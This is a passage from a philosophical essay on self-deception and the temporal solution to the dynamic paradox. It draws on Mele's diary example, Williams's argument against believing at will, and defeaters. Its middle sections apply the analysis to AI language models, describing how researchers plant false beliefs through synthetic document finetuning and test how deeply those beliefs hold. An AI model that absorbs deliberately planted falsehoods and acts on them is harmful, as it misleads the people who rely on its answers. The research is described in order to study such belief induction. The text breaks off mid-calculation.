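# Forgetting where an induced belief came from: the temporal answer to the dynamic paradox of self-deception, and trained AI models

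## The dynamic paradox and the answer that spreads self-deception over time

In self-deception, a person moved by some wish or emotion adopts a false belief and keeps it despite evidence to the contrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) gives roughly this as the minimal definition, and adds that the person may behave in ways that suggest some awareness of the truth. In *Real self-deception* (1997), the philosopher Alfred Mele describes the stock example of a woman who believes, against strong evidence, that her husband is not having an affair. Philosophers dispute almost everything beyond this definition, including whether anyone ever deceives themselves on purpose.

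The traditional approach models self-deception on deception between two people. When A deceives B in the ordinary way, A knows, or at least truly believes, that some proposition p is false, and A intentionally gets B to believe p. If A and B are the same person, she must believe that p is false as the deceiver and that p is true as the victim, so she holds contrary beliefs. She must also bring about the false belief intentionally. The model has some appeal because it separates self-deception from plain error, which is unintentional, and explains why people hold self-deceivers responsible for what they believe.

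### Two paradoxes

The requirement of contrary beliefs produces the *static paradox*, the problem of how one person can believe a proposition and its negation at the same time. Maria Baghramian and Anna Nicholson, in *The Puzzle of Self-Deception*, distinguish a stronger and a weaker version of the problem. Saying that someone believes p and does not believe p is a contradiction. Saying that someone believes p and also believes not-p is jarring but could be true, because a person can hold two beliefs without ever putting them together.

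The requirement of an intention produces the *dynamic paradox*, which concerns how the person gets into that state. In steps:

1. To deceive someone is to get them, intentionally, to believe something false.
2. Anyone who does something intentionally knows what they are doing.
3. So a self-deceiver knows that she is getting herself to believe something false.
4. A trick does not work on a victim who knows about it.
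5. In self-deception the victim is the deceiver, so the victim knows about the trick.
6. So the trick does not work, and nobody deceives themselves.

Mele presents the same difficulty as a dilemma. People who try to deceive themselves without a strategy have no obvious way to succeed, but carrying out a strategy seems bound to undermine it.

A person can face the dynamic paradox without facing the static one. Imagine a woman with no opinion about whether God exists who sets out to become a believer because belief would comfort her. She never holds contrary beliefs, so the static paradox doesn't arise. But she knows that any belief she acquires will come from prayer and religious company that would have worked just as well if God did not exist, and it is hard to see how she could know that and still believe. Dion Scott-Kakures, in *Can You Succeed in Intentionally Deceiving Yourself?* (2012),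 cites José Luis Bermúdez's ranking of what a self-deceiver might intend. From weakest to strongest, she might intend to acquire a certain belief, to acquire a belief that she now thinks false, or to acquire a false belief as such. The weakest intention is enough for the dynamic paradox, which requires only an *induced belief*, meaning a belief that someone deliberately brings about by means that would produce it whether or not it is true.

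### Three ways out

A few philosophers, including Mary Haight and David Kipp, accept the argument and conclude that self-deception cannot occur. Most find this conclusion hard to reconcile with how often people seem to deceive themselves, so they look for a flaw in the argument.

Mele, Mark Johnston, Annette Barnes and Ariela Lazar deny that self-deceivers must intend to deceive themselves. In one everyday sense, to deceive is just to cause a false belief, and people often do that by accident, as when Mele sincerely but wrongly told his son that the boy's keys were on his desk. On this view, a motive separates self-deception from accident. A desire or an anxiety biases how someone handles evidence, and the person needs no plan to mislead herself. Mele draws on a study by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, in which 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a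 disease linked to breast cancer. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the claim less convincing than women who consumed little. Among the men, who were not described as at risk, the difference was much smaller and slightly in the opposite direction. When the reported hazards were modest, the women who consumed a lot of caffeine were as convinced as anyone. Fear of the conclusion seems to have made these women harder to persuade, and nothing in the results suggests that they set out to fool themselves.

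Bermúdez objects that motives are too common to explain self-deception on their own. People want many things to be true but distort the evidence for only some of them, and an intention would explain which ones. Mele replies that being wrong does more harm in some cases than in others, and people are more careful when a comforting mistake would be harmful. If he is right about ordinary cases, the dynamic paradox does not apply to them. But that leaves open what happens when someone does intend to deceive themselves.

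Amélie Rorty, David Pears and Donald Davidson accept that self-deception is intentional but divide the mind. Rorty divides it most strongly, into relatively independent sub-agents with their own beliefs and intentions. Pears posits a separate centre of agency, and Davidson only a boundary between conflicting attitudes. Step 5 then fails, because the deceived part of the person has no access to what the other part is doing. The drawback is a more complicated picture of the mind. Baghramian and Nicholson collect the usual objections: the parts may need parts of their own in order to deceive one another, and deception between two parts of one person is no longer *self*-deception.

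Roy Sorensen and Bermúdez propose the *temporal solution*, in which the deceiving and the being deceived happen at different times, with forgetting in between. Step 5 fails because the victim is the same person some months later, after the forgetting, so there is no need for hidden sub-agents. Sorensen treats self-deception as a single event with parts scattered over time, and thinks it seems paradoxical because we mistake one part for the whole. Bermúdez also disputes step 2. He argues that it may hold for knocking on a door, but that someone engaged in a long project can lose touch with the intention behind it while still carrying it out.

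The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an official who has done something illegal. She destroys the records and plants diary entries and emails that suggest she is innocent, expecting to forget within months that she did so. When investigators arrive a year later, she consults the file and sincerely concludes that she had no part in the crime. This avoids the static paradox as well as the dynamic one, because she believes not-p at the beginning and p at the end, never both at once. The solution requires only ordinary forgetting, which is an example of what Johnston calls *autonomous means*, meaning processes that, once started, produce the belief without further attention from the person who started them.

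The temporal solution may not cover every case of self-deception. In one of Mele's examples, a philosopher goes on thinking well of her article while she reads an accurate and damning rejection letter, so she has no time to forget anything. Critics also object that the solution leaves out the inner tension that people usually associate with self-deception. Both objections count against it as a general theory of self-deception, but neither shows that the trick fails when someone does have the time.

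### Ike's diary

Mele gives the clearest example, though his own account of ordinary cases does not need the temporal solution. Ike is a forgetful prankster who is good at imitating handwriting, and he has already fooled his friends by adding false entries to their diaries. He decides to do the same to himself. In his own diary, under that day's date, he writes, "I was particularly brilliant in class today." He knows that this is false, and he counts on his bad memory to make him forget that. Weeks later he reads the entry and comes to believe that he was brilliant in class that day.

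Ike knows the plan when he writes the entry, but by the day he reads it and forms the belief, he has forgotten the plan. We can keep steps 1 and 2 of the argument, because he intended to produce a false belief and knew what he was doing when he wrote the entry. We can also keep step 4, because the entry would have been useless if he had remembered forging it. We have to reject the assumption, implicit in step 5, that the victim must know at the moment of belief whatever the deceiver knew at the moment of action.

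The Ike who writes is the *inducer*, who plants the belief, and the Ike who reads is the *later believer*. Ike fills both roles here, but they can belong to different people, and his friends filled the second before he did. The trick works only if the later believer no longer has access to how the inducer planted the belief. This requirement is the *forgetting condition*. Exactly what must be forgotten is not obvious, because Mele has Ike count on forgetting that the entry is false, which is not quite the same as forgetting that he forged it.

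The first of Mele's two conclusions is that intentionally deceiving oneself is "unproblematically possible". He argues that if Ike intentionally deceived his friends by doctoring their diaries, it is hard to see why doctoring his own diary would not also count as intentional deception. Ike intended to cause a false belief in himself, and his plan worked.

Mele's other verdict is that such cases are "remote from garden-variety self-deception". Ike consciously sets out to fool himself and consciously carries out the plan, while the woman who trusts her unfaithful husband does not. For a typical case like hers to be intentional, she would need an intention to deceive herself that is hidden from her. Mele allows that such hidden intentions are conceivable but sees no good evidence that they operate in ordinary life. He repeated both verdicts in a 2001 book, and Scott-Kakures quotes them from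 it to attack the first. Whether Ike's case is self-deception at all is still disputed.

The verdicts are consistent. Step 6 is the claim that nobody deceives themselves by intending to, so a single clear counterexample refutes it, however odd the example. The oddness matters only to someone who hoped to learn about the trusting wife from Ike's case. A contrived case is useful for studying how a mind can come to sincerely hold a belief that someone planted in it on purpose, because the inducer, the means and the gap in memory are all easy to see.

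### What it means for a trained model to believe something

Researchers also deliberately plant beliefs in AI language models, the programs behind chatbots. Understanding how they do this requires a few facts about how the models work.

A language model is a large network of connected nodes that takes in text and produces text. What the model has learned is stored in its *weights*, the numbers that set the strengths of the connections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that when the model makes mistakes during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model performs better. In *pretraining*, developers run the model through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, which gives it a broad base of information. *Finetuning* is further training on narrower material, such as a large collection of radiological images. Some training material is synthetic,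 meaning another program generated it.

In ordinary use, a model's weights stay fixed after training, but its *context* changes from one use to the next. The context is the text the model processes to produce an answer, such as the developer's instructions, the user's question, and the conversation so far.

A piece of information can therefore reach a model's answers by two routes, and *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) has a compact notation for the difference. Let $D$ be a document, $Q$ the text that the model then has to predict, and $\theta_0$ its original weights. If $D$ is in the context, the model computes a memory $Z$ from it and predicts with its weights unchanged:

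$$p_{\theta_0}(Q \mid Z)$$

If developers finetune the model on $D$ instead, training turns the weights into new ones, $\theta_T(D)$, and the model predicts with nothing in front of it:

$$p_{\theta_T(D)}(Q \mid \varnothing)$$

The memory $Z$ lasts only as long as the conversation does. The new weights are there in every later conversation.

Philosophers still argue over whether models believe anything, including what they have learned in either of these ways. Researchers meanwhile use a working definition of belief, often an interpretationist one, on which a system has a belief if supposing that it is rational and has that belief predicts its behaviour well enough. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They took 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might need screening for kidney disease, players who might be the hidden villain in a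 party game, and social science experiments whose outcome the model had to forecast. For each case they gave the model sixteen different requests, such as to state a probability, make a decision, or take or refuse a bet. Then they checked whether a single number per case, read as the model's degree of belief, could predict answers that they had held back. For highly capable models it could, ranking the held-back answers correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time. Weaker models were much less coherent. The test covers only yes-or-no matters, but within that range the concept of belief is useful for predicting what a capable model will do.

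For beliefs that someone has planted, a more demanding yardstick is the *belief depth* that Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, devised. One of their false facts is that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the right figure is 350°F. They look at three things:

- *Generality*: does the model use the figure in tasks that never mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget?
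- *Robustness*: does it stand by the figure after longer reflection, or when an opponent argues against it?
- *Internal representations*: inside the network, does the claim resemble claims that are true?

A model believes something, in the working sense, to the extent that it passes these tests. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether models lie, uses a less demanding version that counts an answer as a belief if it stays consistent across related questions. Larger models pass that check more often.

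Training tends to give a model deeper beliefs than prompting does. Slocum and colleagues found that a persuasive prompt got a model to use a false fact in its work, but the belief collapsed under pressure. They often succeeded with *synthetic document finetuning*, which further trains the model on machine-written documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that all treat the claim as true. Even then, the beliefs were brittle when the claim contradicted basic knowledge of the world. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to make prompted beliefs stronger by training models on such documents with the fact itself displayed in the prompt. The resulting beliefs were stronger than those from plain prompting but still too weak to survive sustained argument. So for now, planted beliefs that hold up are mostly in the weights. Smolin and Wilder add that a model's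 degree of belief can shift as it reasons, so it sometimes makes sense to attribute a belief to one ongoing conversation rather than to the model.

Some philosophers would reject this way of talking about models. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that, because training rewards the prediction of tokens (words or fragments of words) from start to finish, any beliefs a model has are about statistical correlations between tokens. On that view, no one can plant a belief about cakes in a model. The objection may be right about what belief ultimately requires. But a model trained on the cake documents will tend to set the oven to 450°F, and belief in the working sense requires only regularities of that sort.

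Unlike Ike, a model may not need a bad memory to meet the forgetting condition. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the AI company Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, describes Claude as something that can lack persistent memory and yet knows that its character emerged through training. If a model cannot recall the documents it learned from, or who wrote them, does it meet the forgetting condition automatically? And if it does, what follows for the beliefs that a developer, or an earlier model, has deliberately planted in it?

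## What exactly the later believer has to lose

Whether a person or a model meets the forgetting condition depends on exactly what they must forget. When Ike writes his diary entry, he knows that it is false, that he made it up, why he did so, and what really happened in class. He may not have to forget all of that, but forgetting only that the entry is false may not be enough.

### One event with several dates

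The temporal solution works only if an act of deception can begin at one time and end at another. Sorensen (1985) defended this idea in *Self-deception and scattered events*, and Baghramian and Nicholson report that he compared self-deception to a puzzle about killing. An assassin shoots a man, and someone shoots the assassin dead a moment later. The wounded man dies after two days. The puzzle is when the assassin killed him. On the day of the shooting the victim was still alive, so it seems too early to say that the assassin had killed him. On the day the victim died, the assassin had been dead for two days and could no longer act.

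The puzzle about when the killing happened goes away if the killing is one event with several parts. The shot, the slow decline and the death each have a date, but the whole killing does not happen on any one of those dates. Self-deception is spread over time in the same way, so one person need not be both deceiver and victim on the same day.

Deception between two people can be spread out in the same way. Mele (2000), in *Self-Deception Unmasked*, gives an example, citing Sorensen. A writes B a letter containing a lie, but has come to believe the lie himself by the time B reads and believes it. A has deceived B, even though A never disbelieved the claim while B believed it. Lynch (2009), in *Prospects for an Intentionalist Theory of Self-Deception*, mentions a starker version in which the writer dies while the letter is in the post. Even Scott-Kakures, who denies that people like Ike deceive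 themselves intentionally, does not object to the gap in time. A golfer still sinks a putt even though her part in it ends when she strikes the ball.

If the event has parts, only the Ike who reads has to be ignorant of anything. Lynch notes that when people set out to deceive a future self, the obstacle is knowing what they did, not what they are doing. That knowledge has several components, and some of them don't prevent the deception.

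### Six things Ike could remember

When Ike writes that he was brilliant in class, he has all of the following in mind:

1. his belief that he was not brilliant;
2. his evidence for that belief, say a memory of giving two wrong answers;
3. the act of writing the entry;
4. his intention to make himself believe it;
5. the fact that he made the entry up;
6. the identity of the person responsible, namely himself.

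If he has forgotten everything on the list except one item by the time he reads the entry, does he still come to believe he was brilliant?

If Ike has kept only the belief that he was not brilliant, he may decide that the entry was a joke, or he may reason that a note made on the day is more reliable than a vague impression weeks later, and change his mind. In the second case, reading the entry removes the old belief, and he didn't have to forget anything beforehand. The old belief must be gone once the trick has worked, because otherwise he would hold contrary beliefs and the static paradox would return. But he can remember that he *used to* think he had done badly without undermining the trick, just as people remember many opinions they have given up.

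Ike only has to lose enough of his evidence for the diary to outweigh what remains. He could remember giving two wrong answers and still believe he gave a brilliant third one, but not if he remembered half an hour of humiliation at the blackboard. Evidence can also disappear without anyone forgetting it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, an official destroys her records, so a year later the file contains nothing that contradicts the entries she planted.

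The trick fails if Ike remembers planting a false entry, but not if he remembers the same act simply as writing in his diary. Remembering it that way probably helps, because honest diarists remember writing their entries too. Johnston's notion of autonomous means includes a similar qualification. As Scott-Kakures quotes him, such a means works without the person attending to it as a "means of producing in me the desired belief", and sometimes works only if she doesn't attend to it that way. Lynch makes a related point about the usual methods of fooling people, such as lying to them or distorting the evidence. The name of each method includes what is wrong with it, so someone who knows she distorted the evidence knows she shouldn't rely on it.

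Suppose next that Ike remembers wanting to end up believing he was brilliant that day, but doesn't remember what he did about it. He now has a reason to check anything flattering more carefully. But the memory doesn't show that the entry is worthless, because there are honest ways to carry out such an intention. Mele points out in passing that someone who wants to believe she is a good driver could improve her driving. If Ike formed his intention before class, he might have stayed up preparing for it.

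Remembering that he made the entry up would defeat Ike's plan even if he remembered nothing else. He would have no opinion about how the class went, so he would have no disbelief to overcome, and he would have forgotten his motive. But he still wouldn't conclude from the entry that he was brilliant. So it would not have been enough for Ike to forget that the entry is false. He also had to forget that he invented it. Mele mentions only the falsehood, but he may mean to cover both, since a person who remembers inventing a diary entry can usually work out that it is false.

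The damaging fact about the diary is that it would have been just as flattering if Ike had done badly, which is not quite the same as its being made up. Suppose Ike had written an honest entry, spilled coffee on it, and forged a replacement page from memory. The replacement is a fake, but it is still good evidence of how the class went. If he instead forges nothing but records only his good answers, every line is true, yet a reader who knew how he had chosen the lines would learn very little about whether he was a good student. Lynch similarly says that if you know you gathered evidence selectively, you know the result is of doubtful value.

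Who is responsible matters only insofar as it affects the other items. If Ike thinks a friend invented the entry, he will distrust it as much as if he remembered inventing it himself. If he knows that he wrote it and thinks it is honest, he will believe it. An example from Scott-Kakures shows that the later believer may even *need* to know part of this. Sammy is a gifted mathematician with no friends, lovers or hobbies. He is happy with that for now, but he expects his talent to fade, and early Alzheimer's disease runs in his family. He fills notebooks with imagined friendships, love affairs and travels so that he will have something to look back on. He also pays people he finds on social media to send him photographs, postcards and letters about intimacies that never happened, and he arranges for a trustee to deliver it all when the time is right. Years later, in a care home, he opens the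 boxes and is delighted, because he now believes he was close to many people.

Sammy has to recognise the notebooks as his own, since a stranger's diary would be no guide to his past. The trustee may know the whole scheme, and the people who sent the letters know their part in it, but their knowledge doesn't disturb Sammy's belief unless one of them tells him. The forgetting condition concerns only what the later believer can access, so other people may know the belief's origin.

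### What the earlier self was trying to do

How much of her intention the later believer must lose depends on which of the three grades in Bermúdez's 2000 ranking it belongs to. One difference between the grades is what she could learn about the belief if she remembered the intention and thought she had carried it out.

If she had the weakest intention, and only wanted to acquire a certain belief, remembering it gives her no reason to doubt that the belief is true. The woman who had no opinion about God and set out to become a believer can infer from her success only that she now believes. Bermúdez (2017), in *Self-deception and Selectivity*, stresses that a person can intend to bring about a belief in herself without intending to deceive herself. According to Jurjako (2013), in *Self-Deception and the Selectivity Problem*, Bermúdez holds that the same is true between two people. For example,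 a car dealer might assure a buyer that a car hasn't been in an accident when he has no idea whether it has. With this kind of intention, the only memory that could threaten the woman's belief is of the means she used, if she remembers that they would have worked just as well had God not existed.

Sammy's intention was of the middle grade, since he meant to acquire a belief he thought was false. If he remembered this intention and thought he had succeeded, he would know that he once believed he had been friendless, though it wouldn't follow that he had been. That knowledge would be enough to undermine his new belief, because a person is rarely wrong about having no friends at all. He therefore has to forget his earlier opinion as well as his intention. On a less certain matter, such as whether a former colleague had disliked him, he could remember the earlier opinion and dismiss it as a mistake.

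The strongest intention is to acquire a false belief as such. Remembering it threatens the belief most, because the intention succeeds only if the belief is false. The later self cannot keep the belief while remembering the intention, connecting it with this particular belief, and thinking that it succeeded. At least one of those three has to be missing. She might remember the plan but think it failed, for example because what she had taken to be false turned out to be true. Or she might have lost track of which belief it concerned. If Ike remembers only that he planted one false entry in a diary of three hundred, he has little reason to doubt any particular entry.

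Mele's description of Ike fits the middle grade, since Mele says only that Ike intended to believe something he knew to be false. But Ike is a prankster, and his prank fails if its victim ends up believing something true. If Ike wanted to hold a false belief for its own sake, he has more to forget than Sammy does, even though they do much the same thing.

### The convert who remembers everything

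The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a counterexample to the view all of this suggests, that the later self must at least forget that the means had nothing to do with the truth. An atheist sets out to make herself believe in God because belief seems the best bet in case God exists. Once she believes, she may well remember her intention and think that by God's grace even this misguided path led her to the truth.

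She remembers all six things on the list: that she was an atheist, what her reasons were, the praying and churchgoing, why she took them up, that she picked them for their effect on her, and that the idea was hers. She has lost only her disbelief, and she lost it by changing her mind. So forgetting is not strictly necessary.

Her belief survives because of what she now thinks about how she acquired it. If she credits grace, she now thinks that God was at work in her prayers and that without God they would not have moved her. On that account, the method would not have led her to believe in a God who did not exist. The reasoning is circular, because she relies on God's existence to vouch for the process that made her believe in God. This is a serious objection to the claim that her belief is well founded, but a weaker one to the claim that she can hold it, which is the claim the dynamic paradox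 challenges. Baghramian and Nicholson describe the paradox as a psychological puzzle more than a logical contradiction, and circular reasoning can reassure people.

She might instead credit luck, admitting that prayer and religious company would have won her over whether or not God existed, but maintaining that they happened to lead her to the truth. This position is stable only if she now has some other reason to believe. Perhaps churchgoing led her to arguments she would never otherwise have read, and she finds them convincing on their merits. Similarly, a traveller who chose a restaurant by tossing a coin can know it is good once she has eaten there. But if the convert has only the conviction that praying produced, "I was lucky" just restates her belief and gives her no reason to keep it.

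Ike could not use either reply. The entry is his only evidence, so he has no independent way to tell that he was lucky. And even if he was brilliant in class that day, that would not explain why an invented entry was correct. Belief in God is unusual because, if true, it offers a possible explanation of how a bad method could have led to it. Ike could avoid the problem with new evidence. If a classmate tells him, wrongly but sincerely, that he was brilliant that day, he can believe it while remembering the whole prank, but he is then relying on the classmate's word instead of the forged entry.

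What the convert and the successfully fooled Ike have in common is weaker than forgetting. The *minimal form* of the forgetting condition is this:

> The later believer must not regard the belief's present support as the product of a process indifferent to truth.

A process is indifferent to the truth of a proposition if it would have produced the same support for that proposition whether or not the proposition was true. The condition is about what the believer thinks of the process, and she may be wrong, as the woman who credits grace is if God does not exist. It is also about the support the belief has now, so the belief can have a disreputable history as long as she has since found better support for it.

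Someone who cannot recall how the inducer planted the belief will usually meet this condition, because she either has no view of the process or thinks it was honest. But lack of memory does not guarantee it, since Sammy's trustee could tell him everything tomorrow. Some people may also see that the support for their belief is worthless and go on believing anyway. They wouldn't need the temporal solution, because the dynamic paradox depends on the assumption that a trick fails once the victim knows about it, which is false of them.

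### Four ways to be without the origin

Except in cases like the convert's, people meet the minimal form because the origin of the belief is unavailable to them. This can happen in four ways, which differ in what would make the origin available again.

The origin may have been recorded and then lost. Sammy counts on this, and presumably Ike does too. Johnston imagines a person who arranges misleading evidence and then takes a drug that causes amnesia. If the memory is gone, she can't recover it by thinking, and she is safe unless she learns the truth from an outside source.

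Or the memory may still exist although the believer can't retrieve it. Ike reads the entry and nothing comes to mind, but a month later he finds the green pen he used and remembers the whole afternoon. On the day he reads the entry, he couldn't tell this apart from complete loss. Brian McLaughlin gives inaccessible beliefs a larger role, suggesting that a self-deceiver's true belief can be inaccessible to her and still help to produce and maintain the false one. Baghramian and Nicholson ask what would keep such a belief inaccessible, and whether it could really have so much influence if it were. These questions don't arise for Ike, because he needs only an ordinary failure of recall, which nothing has to maintain. But any reminder might bring the memory back.

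The believer may also be able to retrieve the origin but simply not attend to it. Lynch's example is Harry, a goalkeeper who has been letting in easy shots. He keeps his mind off them and dwells on the few matches in which he played well, until he believes that he is a good goalkeeper. If a teammate asked him about last Saturday, he could probably describe every goal and, if he were honest, say what he had been avoiding. Lynch sees a possible problem, which is that if Harry avoids these thoughts on purpose, he presumably knows that he is avoiding them, and the dynamic paradox could arise again. Some defenders of the idea reply that repeated avoidance eventually makes him forget the bad performances. In that case inattention is only a stage on the way to one of the other states, and until he forgets, a direct question could be enough to undo the belief.

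Finally, the believer may never have had a record of the origin. Ike's friends were not there when he doctored their diaries, so they have nothing to forget, and a green pen could not remind them of anything. The same is true of almost everyone who is deceived by someone else. A person who deceives herself on purpose can hardly be in this position, because she has to know what she is doing when she starts. Philosophers who write about self-deception pay so much attention to forgetting because it puts the later self in the position that other people's victims are in from the beginning.

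This last possibility matters most for trained models. When developers finetune a model on documents that present it as fact that cakes bake at 450°F, they know that the figure is wrong and why they chose it. If the documents don't mention the plan, the model seems to be in the position of Ike's friends, because it never had a memory of the planting to lose. The same would hold even if an earlier model wrote the documents with the whole plan in its context. The later model would learn of the plan only if someone included it in the training text or told the model afterwards, or if the model worked it out.

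## Why knowing the origin undoes the belief

Ike's plan depends on the assumption that he could not believe his diary entry while remembering that he had made it up. This assumption seems obvious, but it is hard to say why it is true, or whether it always is.

The best-known explanation comes from an argument about a different problem. In *Deciding to Believe* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams tried to show that nobody can believe something at will, the way people can raise an arm. *Deciding to Believe Redux* (Buckareff 2014) acknowledges that philosophers widely regard the argument as a failure. But one step in the argument is very close to the forgetting condition, and Williams's critics have worked out what is right and wrong in it.

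### Williams's argument

Williams thinks it is no accident that people cannot believe something just by deciding to, because beliefs "aim at truth". He contrasts this with blushing, which people cannot do at will only because of how human bodies happen to work. It is easy to imagine someone who could. *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), a course handout on the argument, lists what he meant by the slogan: beliefs can be true or false, believing something is the same as believing that it is true, and saying "I believe it's raining" is a guarded way of asserting that it is raining.

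The handout finds two arguments in Williams's short passage. One concerns the time before the person has the belief. Williams doubts that someone who was about to give herself a "belief", whether or not it was true, could seriously think of it as a belief. Bennett, in *Why is Belief Involuntary?* (1990), replies that she could, because she can think that she is going to believe something false and that she wants to. Ike thinks much the same as he writes in his diary. The handout suggests that Williams's argument depends on an ambiguity. Ike chooses, regardless of the truth, to have a certain belief, but he doesn't choose a belief that he will hold regardless of the truth, because once he has it he will take it to be an accurate record of that day.

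The other argument concerns the time after the belief has arrived. Barbara Winters, in *Believing at Will* (1979), reconstructed it in seven steps, which Buckareff sets out. Slightly reworded, they are:

1. If I acquire a belief at will, I consciously will to acquire it whether or not it is true.
2. If I do that, then afterwards I cannot, in full consciousness, both take myself to have the belief and think that I got it just by willing it.
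3. So there is no belief that I could believe I had acquired at will.
4. If I can never believe that I have acquired a belief at will, I cannot know that I have the ability.
5. So I cannot know that I have it.
6. If I did have it, I would have to know that I did.
7. So I cannot acquire beliefs at will.

Step 2 is the one that matters for self-deception, because it makes knowledge of the origin incompatible with the belief. The later steps concern an ability that Ike doesn't need, since he uses a pen. The phrase "in full consciousness" restricts step 2 to people who have the belief and its origin in mind together, so it doesn't cover someone who knows where a belief came from but never thinks about its origin.

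Williams says little to defend step 2. Cormick and Edelszten (2023), in *"Believing at will is possible" – or is it?*, suggest that he must be relying on two further claims. The first is that if I know I formed a belief at will, I know I have no good evidence for it now. The second is that if I know I have no good evidence for something, I don't believe it. They find this unconvincing. The problem is the first claim, which infers what supports a belief today from how it began.

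### What starts a belief and what keeps it going

Winters attacked this part of step 2. She says she might have first learned where the Louvre is from a schoolteacher and later seen it in Paris. Her belief would now rest on what she saw, so finding out that the teacher had been guessing would give her no reason to change her mind. In the same way, someone could know that she acquired a belief at will and still hold it, provided she thinks she now has better reasons.

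She therefore replaced step 2 with the weaker principle that nobody can believe, in full consciousness, both that she has a certain belief and that this belief is *sustained* at will. Cormick and Edelszten explain the difference between acquiring and sustaining a belief at will by comparing belief to marriage. People in a country with divorce choose both to get married and to stay married, while people in a country without it choose only to get married. Winters allows that belief might be voluntary in this second way, acquired at will but not sustained at will.

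To illustrate the principle, Winters imagines a woman who has to decide to believe that a gentleman, not a hungry tiger, is waiting in the next room. She then walks in, leaving a loaded gun behind, so she seems to believe it. But Winters argues that she can think of herself as believing it only if she takes something as a ground for its truth. She might notice that nothing is growling behind the door, or she might suppose that she once had evidence and has forgotten what it was. The second ground is especially useful to a self-deceiver, because forgetting hides the belief's bad origin and also lets her assume that it had a good one.

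Winters had put the principle more broadly in an earlier paper, *Acquiring Beliefs at Will* (1978), which said that nobody can believe both that she has a certain belief and that no "truth-considerations" sustain it. This version fits Ike better. Even if he remembered the forgery and somehow went on believing, he might be making no continuing effort to believe, so it would be odd to say that he sustained his belief at will. The problem would be that he had no evidence left about whether he was brilliant in class.

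On either version, remembering a belief's bad origin threatens the belief only while it has no other support. That is why the atheist who prayed her way to faith can remember doing so and still believe. It is also why the creationist in *Deciding to Believe Without Self-Deception* (Cook, 1987), who goes to Harvard in order to be persuaded of evolution, can come to believe it without forgetting anything.

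Sometimes the new support comes from the belief itself. In an example from Mark Johnston, quoted by Cormick and Edelszten, someone offers him a million dollars if he can get himself to believe that he will be a millionaire. If he succeeds and is about to receive the money, he knows that he acquired the belief at will, but he also has excellent evidence that it is true. Cormick and Edelszten reply that this explains only how he could keep the belief, not how he could acquire it when he knew he had no justification for it. Ike avoids this difficulty because he acquires his belief only when he reads the entry, which by then looks to him like good evidence.

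### The people of Credam

Bennett objects to Williams by imagining a community called Credam, whose members can acquire beliefs at will. They rarely do, because it rarely occurs to them that it would be good to believe something they don't believe. Occasionally a Credamite gives in to temptation, or does it to amuse his friends, since even a hopeless actor can behave exactly as if something were true by coming to believe it. After he acquires the belief, he forgets that he willed it.

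A Credamite can acquire a belief this way only if he already thought there was some evidence for it, and he wills himself to find that side of the case more probable. The community has paid volunteers to try to acquire beliefs radically at odds with everything else they think, but they have always failed, because they would have had to rearrange too many of their other beliefs to keep up the forgetting.

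Sometimes a Credamite later gets evidence of what he did, perhaps from a friend. He may reject it. If he accepts it, he usually loses the belief he willed, and then he remembers willing it. In a footnote, Bennett adds that some Credamites keep the belief even then because they have come across evidence for it in the meantime, which Winters's principle allows.

Williams asked how people could know they had such an ability if they had to believe, every time they used it, that they had not used it. The Credamites know because they remember using it before. Each of them can list beliefs he once willed himself to have and has since lost, but never one he still holds. So step 3 is false if it covers past beliefs as well as present ones. If it covers only present beliefs, step 4 fails, because a Credamite can learn what he can do from past cases alone. Winters had already objected to step 4, arguing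 that people can learn about their own abilities from reliable witnesses. She also objected to step 6, arguing that someone could have the ability without being aware of it, though Buckareff doubts that anyone could exercise an ability intentionally and never notice.

The Credamites have to forget, as Williams said they would, but his argument also needed it to be impossible for people to have an ability whose successful use they must always forget. Bennett's story describes people who have such an ability. Bennett does not think there could really be Credamites, since he shares Williams's conviction that belief is involuntary, though he tries in his paper to explain why it is and fails. He claims only that nothing in Williams's reasoning rules them out, and that is enough to refute the argument.

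Bennett's story counts against the argument as a whole much more than against step 2. He calls the Credamites' forgetfulness "protective", and they would not need this protection if they could go on believing once they knew what they had done. The story refutes the claim that nobody could believe at will, but it depends on the assumption that a belief rarely survives the discovery that its holder simply willed it.

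Bennett also complains that Williams's reason proves too much. It applies equally to hypnosis, brainwashing, and an imaginary technique in which Bennett snaps his fingers and becomes confident of fine weather tomorrow, because it does not depend on acquiring the belief instantly. Williams accepted that people can acquire beliefs by roundabout methods, so a reason that counts equally against those methods cannot explain why the direct method is impossible. This breadth helps the temporal solution, though. Ike's method is also roundabout, and the solution needs to explain why knowing about *any* such method should endanger the belief it produced.

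### The diary entry as evidence

Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justification, describe more precisely what happens when Ike remembers. They call new information that spoils a reason for believing something a defeater, and they distinguish two kinds. A *rebutting defeater* is a reason to believe the opposite. An *undercutting defeater* removes the support that evidence gave, without being evidence for the opposite. The philosopher John Pollock, who identified undercutting defeat, illustrates it in *Justification and Defeat* with an object that looks red. If someone learns that red lights are shining on the object, and that red lights can make things look red when they aren't, she should stop inferring that it is red. But she has no reason to think that it isn't red, because red things look red under red lights too.

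Sturgeon, in *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar*, gives an example closer to Ike's. A pollster asks 1,000 randomly chosen Texans how they will vote, and 87 percent say Republican. She concludes that roughly 87 percent of Texans will vote Republican. Then she learns that the people she asked had decided their answers by flipping a coin. She still knows what they said, but their answers are no longer evidence of how Texans will vote.

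Remembering that he invented the entry does the same thing to Ike. Suppose that before he opens the diary he thinks there is a 0.2 chance that he was brilliant in class that day. He also thinks that an honest diary would contain this entry with probability 0.6 if he had been brilliant, and with probability 0.05 if he hadn't, since even honest people sometimes flatter themselves. Let $B$ be the claim that he was brilliant and $E$ the fact that the entry is there. When he reads it and takes it to be honest, his degree of belief becomes

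$$P(B \mid E) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.2}{0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.05 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.12}{0.16} = 0.75$$

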